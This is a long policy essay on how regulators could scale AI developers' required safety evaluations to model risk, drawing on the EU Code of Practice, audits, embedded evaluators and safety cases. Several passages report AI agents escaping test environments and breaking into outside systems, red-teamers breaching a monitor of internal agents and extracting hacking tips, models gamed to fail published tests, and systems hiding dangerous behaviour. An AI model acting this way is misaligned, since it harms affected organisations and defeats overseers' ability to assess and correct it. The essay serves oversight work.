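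This is reasonable for a few frontier developers. The independent experts who led the drafting said in a statement that they had assumed the obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the compute threshold, and urged the Commission to raise it, to let providers contest the presumption quickly, or to consider capability as well as compute. If the Commission does none of these things, the Code will require developers far behind the frontier to use frontier methods.

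A developer can avoid some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. There must also be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also raise no materially different risk scenarios and have no known differences that would make it more dangerous.

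The comparison is separate for each risk. If a new model qualifies for relief on one risk, the signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. The model could qualify in biology and still need outside testing in cyber, which is consistent with measuring materiality as a profile. If it qualifies for every risk, the signatory also doesn't have to update its report every six months.

The developer must also know enough about the reference model, such as its capabilities and safeguards. The Code treats a developer as meeting this condition for its own models, but a newcomer may have none and may know too little about a rival's. The relief is therefore most useful to established firms, although the Code does not limit it to them.

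The Code separately lets small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones known as small mid-caps, submit less detailed reports where their size makes this necessary. They can also make one board member responsible for overseeing risk instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. The Code does not set a lower standard for their tests.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

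Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request information, access models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The office's first formal requests for information, sent in late August, asked more of the developers whose models matter more. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for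 information*, adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

If the answers are insufficient, the office can run its own evaluation of the model, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability. These steps also go from light to heavy. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have announced any such evaluation.

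The European Commission's most prominent inquiry concerns evaluations in the summer during which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. In October, the Commission asked both companies for information about the incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act covered the incidents. Some argued that the Act applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market.

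The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case on those grounds would show how carefully a developer must run its tests, but it might not show how many tests the Commission may demand.

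The AI Office's capacity limits what it can check. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported, before the powers took effect, that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. A Pour Demain report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If one team needed 20 working days to evaluate a model for a single risk, it would need 800 working days, or more than three years, to cover all four risks for one model from each of ten providers. The office will therefore have to rely mostly on developers' reports and reserve its own tests for the most material models.

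A regulator may also learn about weak evaluations from insiders. An employee is more likely than an outsider to know that a reassuring score came from a half-hearted test. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a confidential tool that people who work with providers can use to report violations.

### Whether a small provider should have to do less

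Mougan and colleagues count a provider's size and capacity when they weigh the burden of an evaluation. This is uncontroversial when a small developer's model is also less dangerous. The difficult case is a small developer whose model is as dangerous as a large developer's. The twelve-person virology firm would be an example if the Commission designated its model. A €5m test might cost the firm more than it earns in a year, but would be a minor expense for a frontier developer.

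If a small firm can't pay for a required evaluation, it may have to abandon the model or sell itself to a larger rival. Requirements that only the largest developers can afford would leave the market to them, and society would lose whatever the small firms might have built. A small team may also lack the skill to run a complex test properly, in which case the test would cost more and provide less information.

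The argument against leniency is that victims of an attack suffer the same harm whatever the developer's size. In the invented example, the expected harm at a 2% prior is €40m with the cheap test and €5m with the costly one. Exempting the firm from the costly test would save it €4.9m but add €35m to the expected harm, most of which would fall on people with no stake in the firm.

A regulator could allow for capacity by counting each euro the small firm spends on testing as more than one euro. At a 2% prior, it would have to count each euro as about seven for the cheap test to be the better choice. At a 0.5% prior, a weight of about 1.8 would be enough. Capacity can therefore reasonably decide close cases, but the weight would have to be implausibly large to excuse a developer whose model is likely to be dangerous.

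Mougan and colleagues also ask how far a provider's constraints are self-inflicted. A start-up that spends €40m on chips and budgets nothing for testing has a weak claim to leniency. They would also consider the release strategy. The virology firm could offer its model only to a few vetted laboratories at first, which would reduce the danger and so might justify lighter testing.

The Code handles the problem better by reducing paperwork and offering help without changing the standard of testing. Solvency II treats small insurers similarly. But under the Code, the AI Office only "may provide support or resources" to small firms, so they can't count on it. A public fund for outside evaluations, or a shared set of tests, would make it easier to hold everyone to the same standard.

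### Precaution and burden

The expected-cost calculation requires a prior, but a regulator may have little basis for choosing one for a new kind of model. The precautionary principle, also binding in EU law, allows regulators to act against a serious risk before the evidence is complete. Mougan and colleagues reconcile this principle with proportionality by giving considerable weight to continued testing until evaluators are adequately confident in their estimate.

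Ordinary arithmetic already supports considerable caution. Suppose the regulator can't tell whether the right prior is 2% or 0.02%. The expected loss is about €30m if it wrongly chooses the cheap test and about €4.6m if it wrongly chooses the costly one. The costly test is therefore the better choice unless the regulator is at least 87% sure that the lower prior is right.

But precaution can also justify endless testing, because no evaluation can prove that a model is harmless. The most realistic tests are themselves risky, as the break-ins of summer 2026 showed, so a regulator can't assume that another test is always the cautious choice. Neither the Code nor the paper gives a figure for how much confidence is enough.

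A regulator could stop requiring tests when the next one isn't worth its cost. In the invented example, a further €5m test is worth its cost only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 0.11%. A model that starts at 2% and passes the cheap test still has a 0.8% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator should require the costly test. If the model passes that too, the chance falls to about 0.04% and testing can stop.

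The 0.04% figure assumes that the costly test catches 95% of the dangerous models that the cheap one missed. If both tests use the same weak prompts, they will tend to miss the same models, and the real chance of danger could remain well above that figure. The regulator would then learn more from a different kind of test, or from another evaluator, than from a larger version of the same test.

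## Comparing a developer's assessed practice with the expected level

To find a gap, a regulator has to know how a developer tests its models. Published results are a poor guide, because when a model fails a cyber test, readers can't tell how hard the evaluators tried to make it succeed. Somebody has to examine the test runs, the settings and the decisions that followed. That could be the developer, an outside auditor, an evaluator working inside the company or the regulator, and each would see different things.

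### The developer's own account

At Lloyd's, boards attest every year to the level they believe they have reached, and an AI regulator could ask the same of a developer's board. No one has better access to the evidence than the board, but it also has a reason to rate the developer's practice too highly, since a higher assessed level means a smaller gap from the expected level.

Well-chosen questions leave less room for generous scoring. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire of 60 statements based on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk framework. The statements describe verifiable actions, such as regularly evaluating and documenting bias, rather than making general claims, such as that a system is fair. For safety evaluations, a developer's board might attest that staff ran every cyber task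 at least ten times on a version of the model without safety training. An auditor could disprove this statement much more easily than a claim that elicitation was thorough.

Dotan and colleagues also criticise maturity models for assuming that every company improves in the same order, often starting with a written policy. Small companies may do the work first and write the policy later, and one start-up worried that assessors would overlook its work for that reason. An assessor who counts policies would underrate a 15-person developer that tests well but has few written policies. The developer would still need to keep logs of its tests, but that takes much less effort than writing a policy manual.

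Before the board signs, it can have internal auditors check the claims. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and should have unrestricted access to the company's information. The team could audit the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) or the company's governance. Findings about the model go out of date fastest, because new jailbreaks and prompting methods keep appearing, while findings about governance last longest. A regulator could therefore accept last year's audit of who has the power to stop a release, but ask for a recent audit of the model's tests.

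### Outside auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal auditors too dependent on their employer to provide credible assurance on their own. They propose audits by independent organisations with access to confidential information, and sort these audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, not how good the developer's practice is, so an audit at a high level can still conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor.

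| Level | Time and access | Problems it can detect | Problems it may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, and some documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1m or more |
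| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major hidden training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

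Two developers could both be assessed as Established on very different evidence. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, while an AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's evaluations and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. A regulator should therefore record the assurance level next to the assessed level, and give "Established, AAL-1" less weight than "Established, AAL-2".

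Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might include, for example, any company that had produced, within the past year, a system within three months of the state of the art at the time. This is a simple way to match assurance to materiality based on capability rather than size. But it measures general capability, so it would leave out the twelve-person virology firm if the firm's model were dangerous in biology and mediocre at everything else.

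In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that auditors had carried out early AAL-1 pilots, and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. Until then, a regulator has to accept that a determined developer could deceive its auditors.

An auditor may also go easy on a developer that pays it. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, the auditor may want to be hired again. In other industries, auditors treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. There are so few frontier developers that AI auditors may struggle to stay below such a limit. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to find other ways to pay auditors, and at AAL-3 they would not allow the audited company to pay at all. This problem will arise in Illinois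 from 2028, when large developers there must hire an auditor every year.

If a developer refuses without good reason to share information the auditor requests, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. In a materiality scheme, a developer that withheld its elicitation records could receive the lowest assessed level for elicitation, so that it couldn't get a better assessment by hiding weak practice than by admitting it.

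### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who sees only what a developer hands over can miss problems in the systems the developer's staff use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee, usually in the developer's offices. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already host inspectors in this way. The proposal focuses on risks from AI that developers use internally, which evaluators can't assess well by sending questions to a model from outside.

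Evaluators have tried this twice. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

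The Anthropic visit is good evidence that one person can find real weaknesses in a short time. The OpenAI visit suggests that being on site doesn't guarantee access to what matters. Both visits were too narrow to show whether embedded evaluators could assess a whole company's practice.

By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, whether or not its rivals did the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had expressed general support without committing their companies to anything. The value of these pledges depended on terms that developers and evaluators still had to settle, such as how long evaluators would stay and what they would be allowed to publish.

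Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would state whether the removals affected its conclusions. A senior employee would be accountable for the developer's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board. As the practice matures, evaluators would also take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

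A regulator that assesses evaluation practice would want an evaluator embedded with the developer from the start. The evaluator might learn from the engineers that a model solved far more hacking tasks with better tools than it did in the published test. This would bear directly on the level of practice the regulator should expect, but someone who read only the developer's report would not learn of it.

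### The regulator's own view

A regulator can demand records from every developer and compare them. An auditor with two clients may think that ten runs per task is normal, while the regulator may know that most developers at the same level do fifty. Unlike the auditor, the regulator also doesn't risk losing a fee if its findings displease a developer. Its weakness is limited staff. The European AI Office, for example, has 40 people working on safety.

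The regulator could therefore take evidence from the other three assessors but set the assessed level itself, as Lloyd's does when it disagrees with a board. It could reserve its own inspections for the most material developers and for cases where the board and the auditor disagree. If a board attests to Advanced elicitation and its auditor finds Intermediate, the regulator should be able to resolve the disagreement by reviewing the test logs for a few days.

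### Existing ratings of developers

Researchers have tried to grade developers, mostly from published documents. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading companies' safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, such as credibility, robustness and external scrutiny. Each grade is defined partly by whether the company's effort is "commensurate with the stakes". A framework gets an A on a criterion if the effort clearly matches the stakes, and a C if it falls just short of that.

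This wording comes close to a comparison with materiality. But it refers to the stakes of catastrophic AI risk in general, and the rubric has no method for deciding that one developer's stakes are higher than another's. Alaga and colleagues graded only hypothetical frameworks, so their paper doesn't show whether graders would adjust for differences in stakes themselves.

SaferAI, a non-profit, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The criteria come from risk management in established high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

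Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere was last at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues then combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices. The gap between the combined score and the median was largest in risk governance, at 75% against 20%.

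The scores measure what companies promise in one document, so a company with a short framework would score badly even if its tests were excellent, and a detailed framework would score well even if the company ignored it. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that SaferAI had scored. The 65 criteria and their weights were the same for every company, so Cohere's score of 8% doesn't show whether its framework was inadequate for the models it makes.

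The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, assesses what companies do as well as what they promise. For the summer edition, the institute collected public evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

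The institute told its experts to apply absolute standards "regardless of company size or geography", which is fair for comparing companies with one another. But a regulator can't tell from Mistral's F or Anthropic's C+ how far either company is from its expected level, because the grades don't reflect how dangerous each company's models are. Anthropic could be further below its expected level than a company with a worse grade.

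### Whether raters agree

These ratings provide little evidence that different people would give the same developer the same score. Alaga and colleagues warn that their criteria are hard to measure and that graders may be inconsistent, especially in the middle of the scale. At SaferAI, one researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything until few disagreements remained. This process doesn't measure how much the researchers agreed at first. SaferAI does publish its reasons for all 780 scores, so outsiders can check them. The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

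Comparing the ratings doesn't settle the question either. SaferAI rated Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, while the institute's experts rated Google DeepMind clearly higher. But SaferAI scored only frameworks, and the institute scored much more. The experts also rated Google DeepMind higher on frameworks alone, using SaferAI's indicators. By then both companies had published new versions of their frameworks, so the difference could come from the documents as easily as from the raters.

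A regulator could measure agreement by having two assessors rate the same developer separately. Suppose they choose the same level for 70% of the items, but would have matched on 40% by chance because most of their ratings fall in the middle of the scale. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5

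The assessors achieved only half of the agreement possible beyond chance. That would be a serious problem for a four-level scheme, because a one-level disagreement can determine whether a developer has a gap.

### CEDAR-42001 and its targets

*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) adjusts the expected level to what is at stake. Its method assesses organisations whose AI systems control physical machines, such as robots and self-driving cars. It starts from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

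1. An assessor answers 159 questions about the organisation's practices. Fixed rules then determine whether each practice meets the standard.
2. The assessor scores each practice from 0 to 4 on traceability, operation, monitoring, improvement and integration with the rest of the system.
3. Further rules convert the five scores into one of five maturity levels. The fourth level requires good enough scores for both monitoring and improvement, so excellent records can't make up for poor monitoring.
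4. The method sets a target level from the physical harm that a failure could cause and from how critical the practice is to safety or security.
5. It records the difference between the maturity level and the target, identifies the score that is holding the practice back and recommends an action.

These are nearly the same steps as in a materiality scheme, although each target applies to a practice rather than a whole company. The targets also depend on consequences, not on the company's size. But the method covers management practices and doesn't test how dangerous a system is, so an AI regulator could borrow its structure but would need different questions.

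Surve and colleagues tried this comparison on an invented company that runs a fleet of mobile robots. The company met the standard on 143 of the 159 questions. Of those 143 practices, only 49 (34.3%) counted as "high assurance", which required an average score of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and integration. The example shows that an organisation can pass an audit of its procedures while having little evidence that most of them work. Because the company is invented, the result can't show how common this problem is.

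The share depends heavily on how the scores are combined.

| Rule for high assurance | Share of the 143 practices |
|---|---|
| Average of the three scores at least 2.25 | 44.1% |
| Average of the three scores at least 2.5 (the original rule) | 34.3% |
| Average of the three scores at least 2.75 | 22.4% |
| Average of the three scores at least 2.5, and no score below 2 | 30.1% |
| Average of all five scores at least 2.5 | 46.2% |

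Adding a minimum for each score removed six of the 49 practices, whereas moving the threshold by a quarter of a point changed the result much more. The scores are whole numbers, so averages of 2.25, 2.5 and 2.75 require totals of at least 7, 8 and 9 across the three scores. Each step in the threshold therefore corresponds to one point on one score. An assessor who gave every practice one more point on a single score could raise the share from 34.3% to as much as 44.1%. Surve and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether different assessors would agree.

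They also tried the method on Cruise, a robotaxi company whose car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Public records contained enough evidence to answer only 51 of the 159 questions. The method leaves unanswered questions out of its maturity averages, which is sensible for researchers working from public records. A regulator that did the same would let a developer raise its average by withholding evidence of its worst practice.

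### Working out one developer's gap

Suppose developer A, the 15-person firm whose first model was dangerous only in cyber, now sells access to a stronger model, which is at level 4 in cyber and level 2 in chemical and biological weapons. The model works for long periods without supervision, so the regulator puts it at level 3 for loss of control. On the same scale, 1 is Foundational practice and 4 is Advanced. An auditor assesses how A tests the model.

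| Domain | Expected level | Assessed level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Chemical and biological | 2 | 4 | None (2 above) |
| Loss of control | 3 | 3 | None |

The expected and assessed levels both average 3, so a regulator that compared the averages would find no gap. But A tests its model's most dangerous capability with only Intermediate methods, and its excellent biology tests can't show whether the model can break into a power company.

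A may have this gap because its founders were biologists. If Intermediate testing takes four weeks per domain and Advanced testing takes 20, A spends 20 weeks on biology and four on cyber. It could swap these amounts and close the gap without spending more time in total, although it would probably have to hire different people.

Within the cyber domain, the regulator must combine several areas of practice, such as elicitation, realism and reporting, into one level. Averaging them causes the same problem here. If A used realistic simulations and wrote excellent reports but relied on basic prompts, the results would still understate what the model can do. CEDAR-42001's approach works better because it identifies the weakness that holds the level down. A's plan should then improve elicitation instead of adding more tasks to a test that is already realistic enough.

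### Averages and caps

An alternative to averaging is to let the worst result limit the overall rating, as Lloyd's does with its hurdles. This limit should depend on the gap between the assessed and expected levels, not on the assessed level itself. Suppose developer X has expected levels of 4, 1 and 1 and meets them exactly, while developer Y has an expected level of 4 in every domain and reaches 3 in each. A limit based on the assessed level would cap X at 1 and Y at 3, even though X meets every expectation and Y meets none.

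| Measure | A | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the averages | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average gap, ignoring domains above the expected level | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest gap | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest assessed level | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The lowest assessed level makes X look worst, although X does everything the regulator expects. Either kind of average makes Y look worse than A. Only the largest gap ranks A as worst, which is right if one badly tested capability is enough for a catastrophe. But the largest gap can mislead because it doesn't reflect how many domains fall short. Y falls short in three domains, and its largest gap would still be 1 if it fell short in only one. A regulator could use the largest gap to decide how urgent a case is and the number of gaps to decide how much work the developer's plan must cover.

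Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, but suggest a formula for anyone who needs one. It weights a developer's scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, then multiplies them together. Multiplication penalises uneven scores. Before weighting, scores of 4, 4 and 1 give 16, while 3, 3 and 3 give 27, although both sets average 3. But the weights don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every developer's result by the same number. To make effectiveness count for more, the formula would have to raise that score to a power, for example by squaring it.

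A cap can also hide differences between developers. If the lowest of the six domain grades in the *AI Safety Index* set each company's overall grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Meta would get the same grade as Mistral, although Meta did better in five of the six domains.

Caps are also sensitive to mistakes by assessors. Suppose that a developer meets every expectation, but that an assessor has a 10% chance of marking each item one level too low. With one rating for each of the three domains, the chance of at least one false gap is 27%:

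1 − 0.9³ = 0.27

If the cap applied to all eight areas of practice in the illustrative matrix, in each of the three domains, there would be 24 ratings and a 92% chance of a false gap. A regulator that caps the overall rating should therefore base the cap on only a few very important ratings.

The regulator could also require a second assessor to confirm each gap. If the two make mistakes independently, the chance of at least one false gap across 24 ratings falls to about 21%. But requiring confirmation also misses more real gaps: if each assessor finds a real gap 80% of the time, both find it only 64% of the time. The regulator could therefore act on one assessor's finding when the response is mild, and wait for confirmation before a drastic one.

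### Matching the response to the gap

CEDAR-42001 recommends correcting a practice that breaches the standard, strengthening one that meets the standard but misses its target, and gathering more evidence on one that nobody could assess. Its rules don't make the response stricter the longer a gap lasts, but the illustrative schedule below does.

| Gap in a domain | When found | Still open after three months | Still open after six months |
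|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Written plan with dates | Outside testing | Limits on new releases |
| Two levels | Written plan and outside testing | Limits on new releases | Limits on existing products |
| Three levels | Outside testing, and no new release until it is complete | Limits on existing products | Withdrawal of the dangerous functions |

Suppose the auditor finds that A's practice in cyber is two levels below the expected level. A must submit a plan and let an outside evaluator run the tests that A can't yet run. This protects the public in the meantime, because the regulator can learn how dangerous the model is without waiting for A to hire experts. If the tests show that the model is only at level 3 in cyber, the expected level falls and the gap shrinks to one level, even though A's practice hasn't changed.

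Suppose instead that the tests confirm level 4, and that A's own practice reaches level 3 by 1 June. A now has a one-level gap that has been open for three months, so the outside testing continues but A can still release new models. The regulator should count from 1 March, not from the last improvement. Otherwise, A could restart the count by making a small improvement every few months. If the gap is still there on 1 September, the regulator limits new releases.

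The limits should apply to the domain with the gap. Developer A could still release an update that improves its model's translation, but not one that lets the model run programs on other people's computers. If the gap persisted and the regulator had to restrict the existing product, it could start by allowing only vetted customers to use the cyber functions.

Stricter responses also need better evidence. A regulator can ask for a plan based on the board's own attestation, because a mistake only creates some paperwork for the developer. Before it limits a release, it should have something closer to an AAL-2 audit, and a second assessor should have confirmed the finding. It could also give developers more time to close gaps they report themselves than gaps an auditor finds, so that boards have less reason to overstate their level.

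The periods in the schedule are too short for some cases and too long for others. A developer that is one level short of Intermediate is less dangerous than one that is one level short of Advanced, so the regulator could give it six months before requiring outside testing. But if A decides to publish its new model's weights, even three months is too long, because A can't recall them later. It would have to close the cyber gap before publishing.

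## Whether principle-based oversight can work for AI developers

Rules written in advance can't determine whether a developer's elicitation was thorough enough or its simulated attacks realistic enough. A materiality scheme therefore needs principle-based oversight, which leaves such judgements to the regulator. Lloyd's can work this way partly because it has known its firms for years and can refuse their business plans, but an AI regulator may have neither that familiarity nor that power.

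### When principles work better than rules

Schuett and colleagues argue that a requirement should be specific only if regulators understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. The case for specific rules is also stronger when firms badly need legal certainty or when their interests differ sharply from the public's.

Schuett and colleagues apply these tests to each requirement separately and reach different conclusions. They think evaluation duties should stay abstract for now, because elicitation still depends more on skill than on established methods, and the best technique can differ from one model to the next. A developer's own staff usually know best how to get the most out of its model, so they would keep detailed protocols out of legislation, regulations and even voluntary standards. Reporting duties can already be specific, because governments know roughly what information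 they need and developers have commercial reasons to withhold it.

A materiality scheme could follow the same division. A rule might require every developer to report its token budget, number of runs and the model version tested. A principle would require elicitation to match what a likely attacker could achieve. A rule that fixed the token budget would have become outdated. If a regulator had required 1 million tokens per task in 2024, a developer could comply in 2026 with tests that miss much of what its model can do, since recent models were still improving at 50 million tokens on cyber tasks.

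Specific rules also encourage firms to pass the test without achieving its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during it. A developer could similarly train its model to give wrong answers to a published list of hacking questions without making it any less useful to a hacker.

Principles also have a weakness, because the developer makes the first decision about what is adequate and has commercial reasons to spend too little. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend principles only with close oversight. Regulators would need investigative powers, the discretion to correct poor practice and help from independent evaluators. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. This demands a lot of expertise, but less than writing detailed rules would, because it is easier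 to judge whether a practice is adequate than to specify an adequate one in advance.

As good practice becomes clear, more of the requirements should become rules. Some of this has happened since 2024. The European Code of Practice's minimum of 20 working days for most evaluations is close to a rule, and a regulator could now require repeated runs and error margins from everyone. American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island. But nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology first, whereas AI regulators started with less expertise than the industry.

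The argument also assumes that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues would apply the regime only to frontier developers, and the assumption is reasonable for the few very large companies they had in mind. But a capability-based measure would also cover a 15-person firm with a dangerous model, and such a firm may have nobody who can work out what "adequate" means. Small developers therefore need more rules than this argument suggests.

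### How a developer argues that its system is safe enough

A developer held to a principle such as "frontier systems should be safe" needs a way to show that it complies. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, firms write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers could do the same. The developer would write the case before a major decision, such as a release, and an independent reviewer would check it before the company's board or a regulator decides.

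Their sketch of a safety case has four parts:

- The objective is a chance of less than one in 10 million per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths.
- The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event.
- The evidence includes evaluation results, reports from outside red-teamers and forecasts of how much users could improve the model.
- The scope covers a stated form of release and a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools. After that, the developer has to write a new case.

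A developer can't demonstrate such a low rate from experience, because the arithmetic that applies to clean test runs would require 30 million years without an event. The developer has to argue indirectly, from what the model can't do or from the strength of its safeguards, and that argument is only as reliable as the evaluations supporting it.

Reviewers presume that a system is unsafe until its developer convinces them otherwise. The developer must also justify its own standards. For example, if it shows that its model is below its capability threshold for biology, it must also explain why a model below that threshold is safe enough. That would help a regulator overseeing developers that all define their thresholds differently.

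Critics object that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and reviewers may not notice a bad one. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. They also list the capacity to review safety cases among the problems developers and regulators still have to solve.

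To illustrate the size of that problem, suppose ten developers each submit four safety cases a year, and each review takes four specialists 30 working days. The 40 reviews would take 4,800 person-days, or about 22 people working full-time for a year. A regulator could reduce the work by requiring full safety cases only in domains where it expects Advanced practice, and accepting a short statement with screening results where it expects Foundational.

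### Which of Lloyd's advantages an AI regulator has

Six features of the insurance market make it easier to supervise by principle: data on losses, visible outcomes, many comparable firms, a shared fund, the power to restrict business, and expert supervisors.

Insurers pay thousands of claims a year, so a supervisor can compare a syndicate's forecasts with its results. AI regulators have far fewer incidents to learn from, though they will have more as developers comply with the new duties to report them. The British government has also budgeted £40m for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The added evidence should help most with cyber risks, where small incidents are likely to be frequent. It will reveal little about engineered pandemics, although Lloyd's has a similar problem with the rarest catastrophes.

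Outcomes are also harder to see. Poor underwriting usually leads to losses within a few years, but a developer can test its models badly for years without any visible harm. Safeguards are a partial exception. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours. A regulator could track how long such attacks take across developers and releases, and count how often outsiders find a dangerous ability that the developer's own tests missed. Neither method would work well for loss of control, because a capable system might hide the relevant behaviour.

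Lloyd's can compare dozens of managing agents that do similar business, whereas the European Code's drafters had only 5 to 15 providers in mind. Quartiles mean little in such a small group. If all the leading developers neglect the same test, the regulator may wrongly conclude that their shared practice is adequate. However, a small team of supervisors can get to know ten developers well.

AI developers have no equivalent of Lloyd's central fund, so none of them pays when another causes harm. They do share a reputation, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the damage that an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island would do to the whole industry. But each developer would bear only part of that damage, so it has too little reason to prevent it. A developer might even win customers from the rival that caused the accident.

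The European Commission can cut off a company's access to the EU market and interview its staff during investigations, according to WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Using these powers may be politically risky. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890m fine for Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

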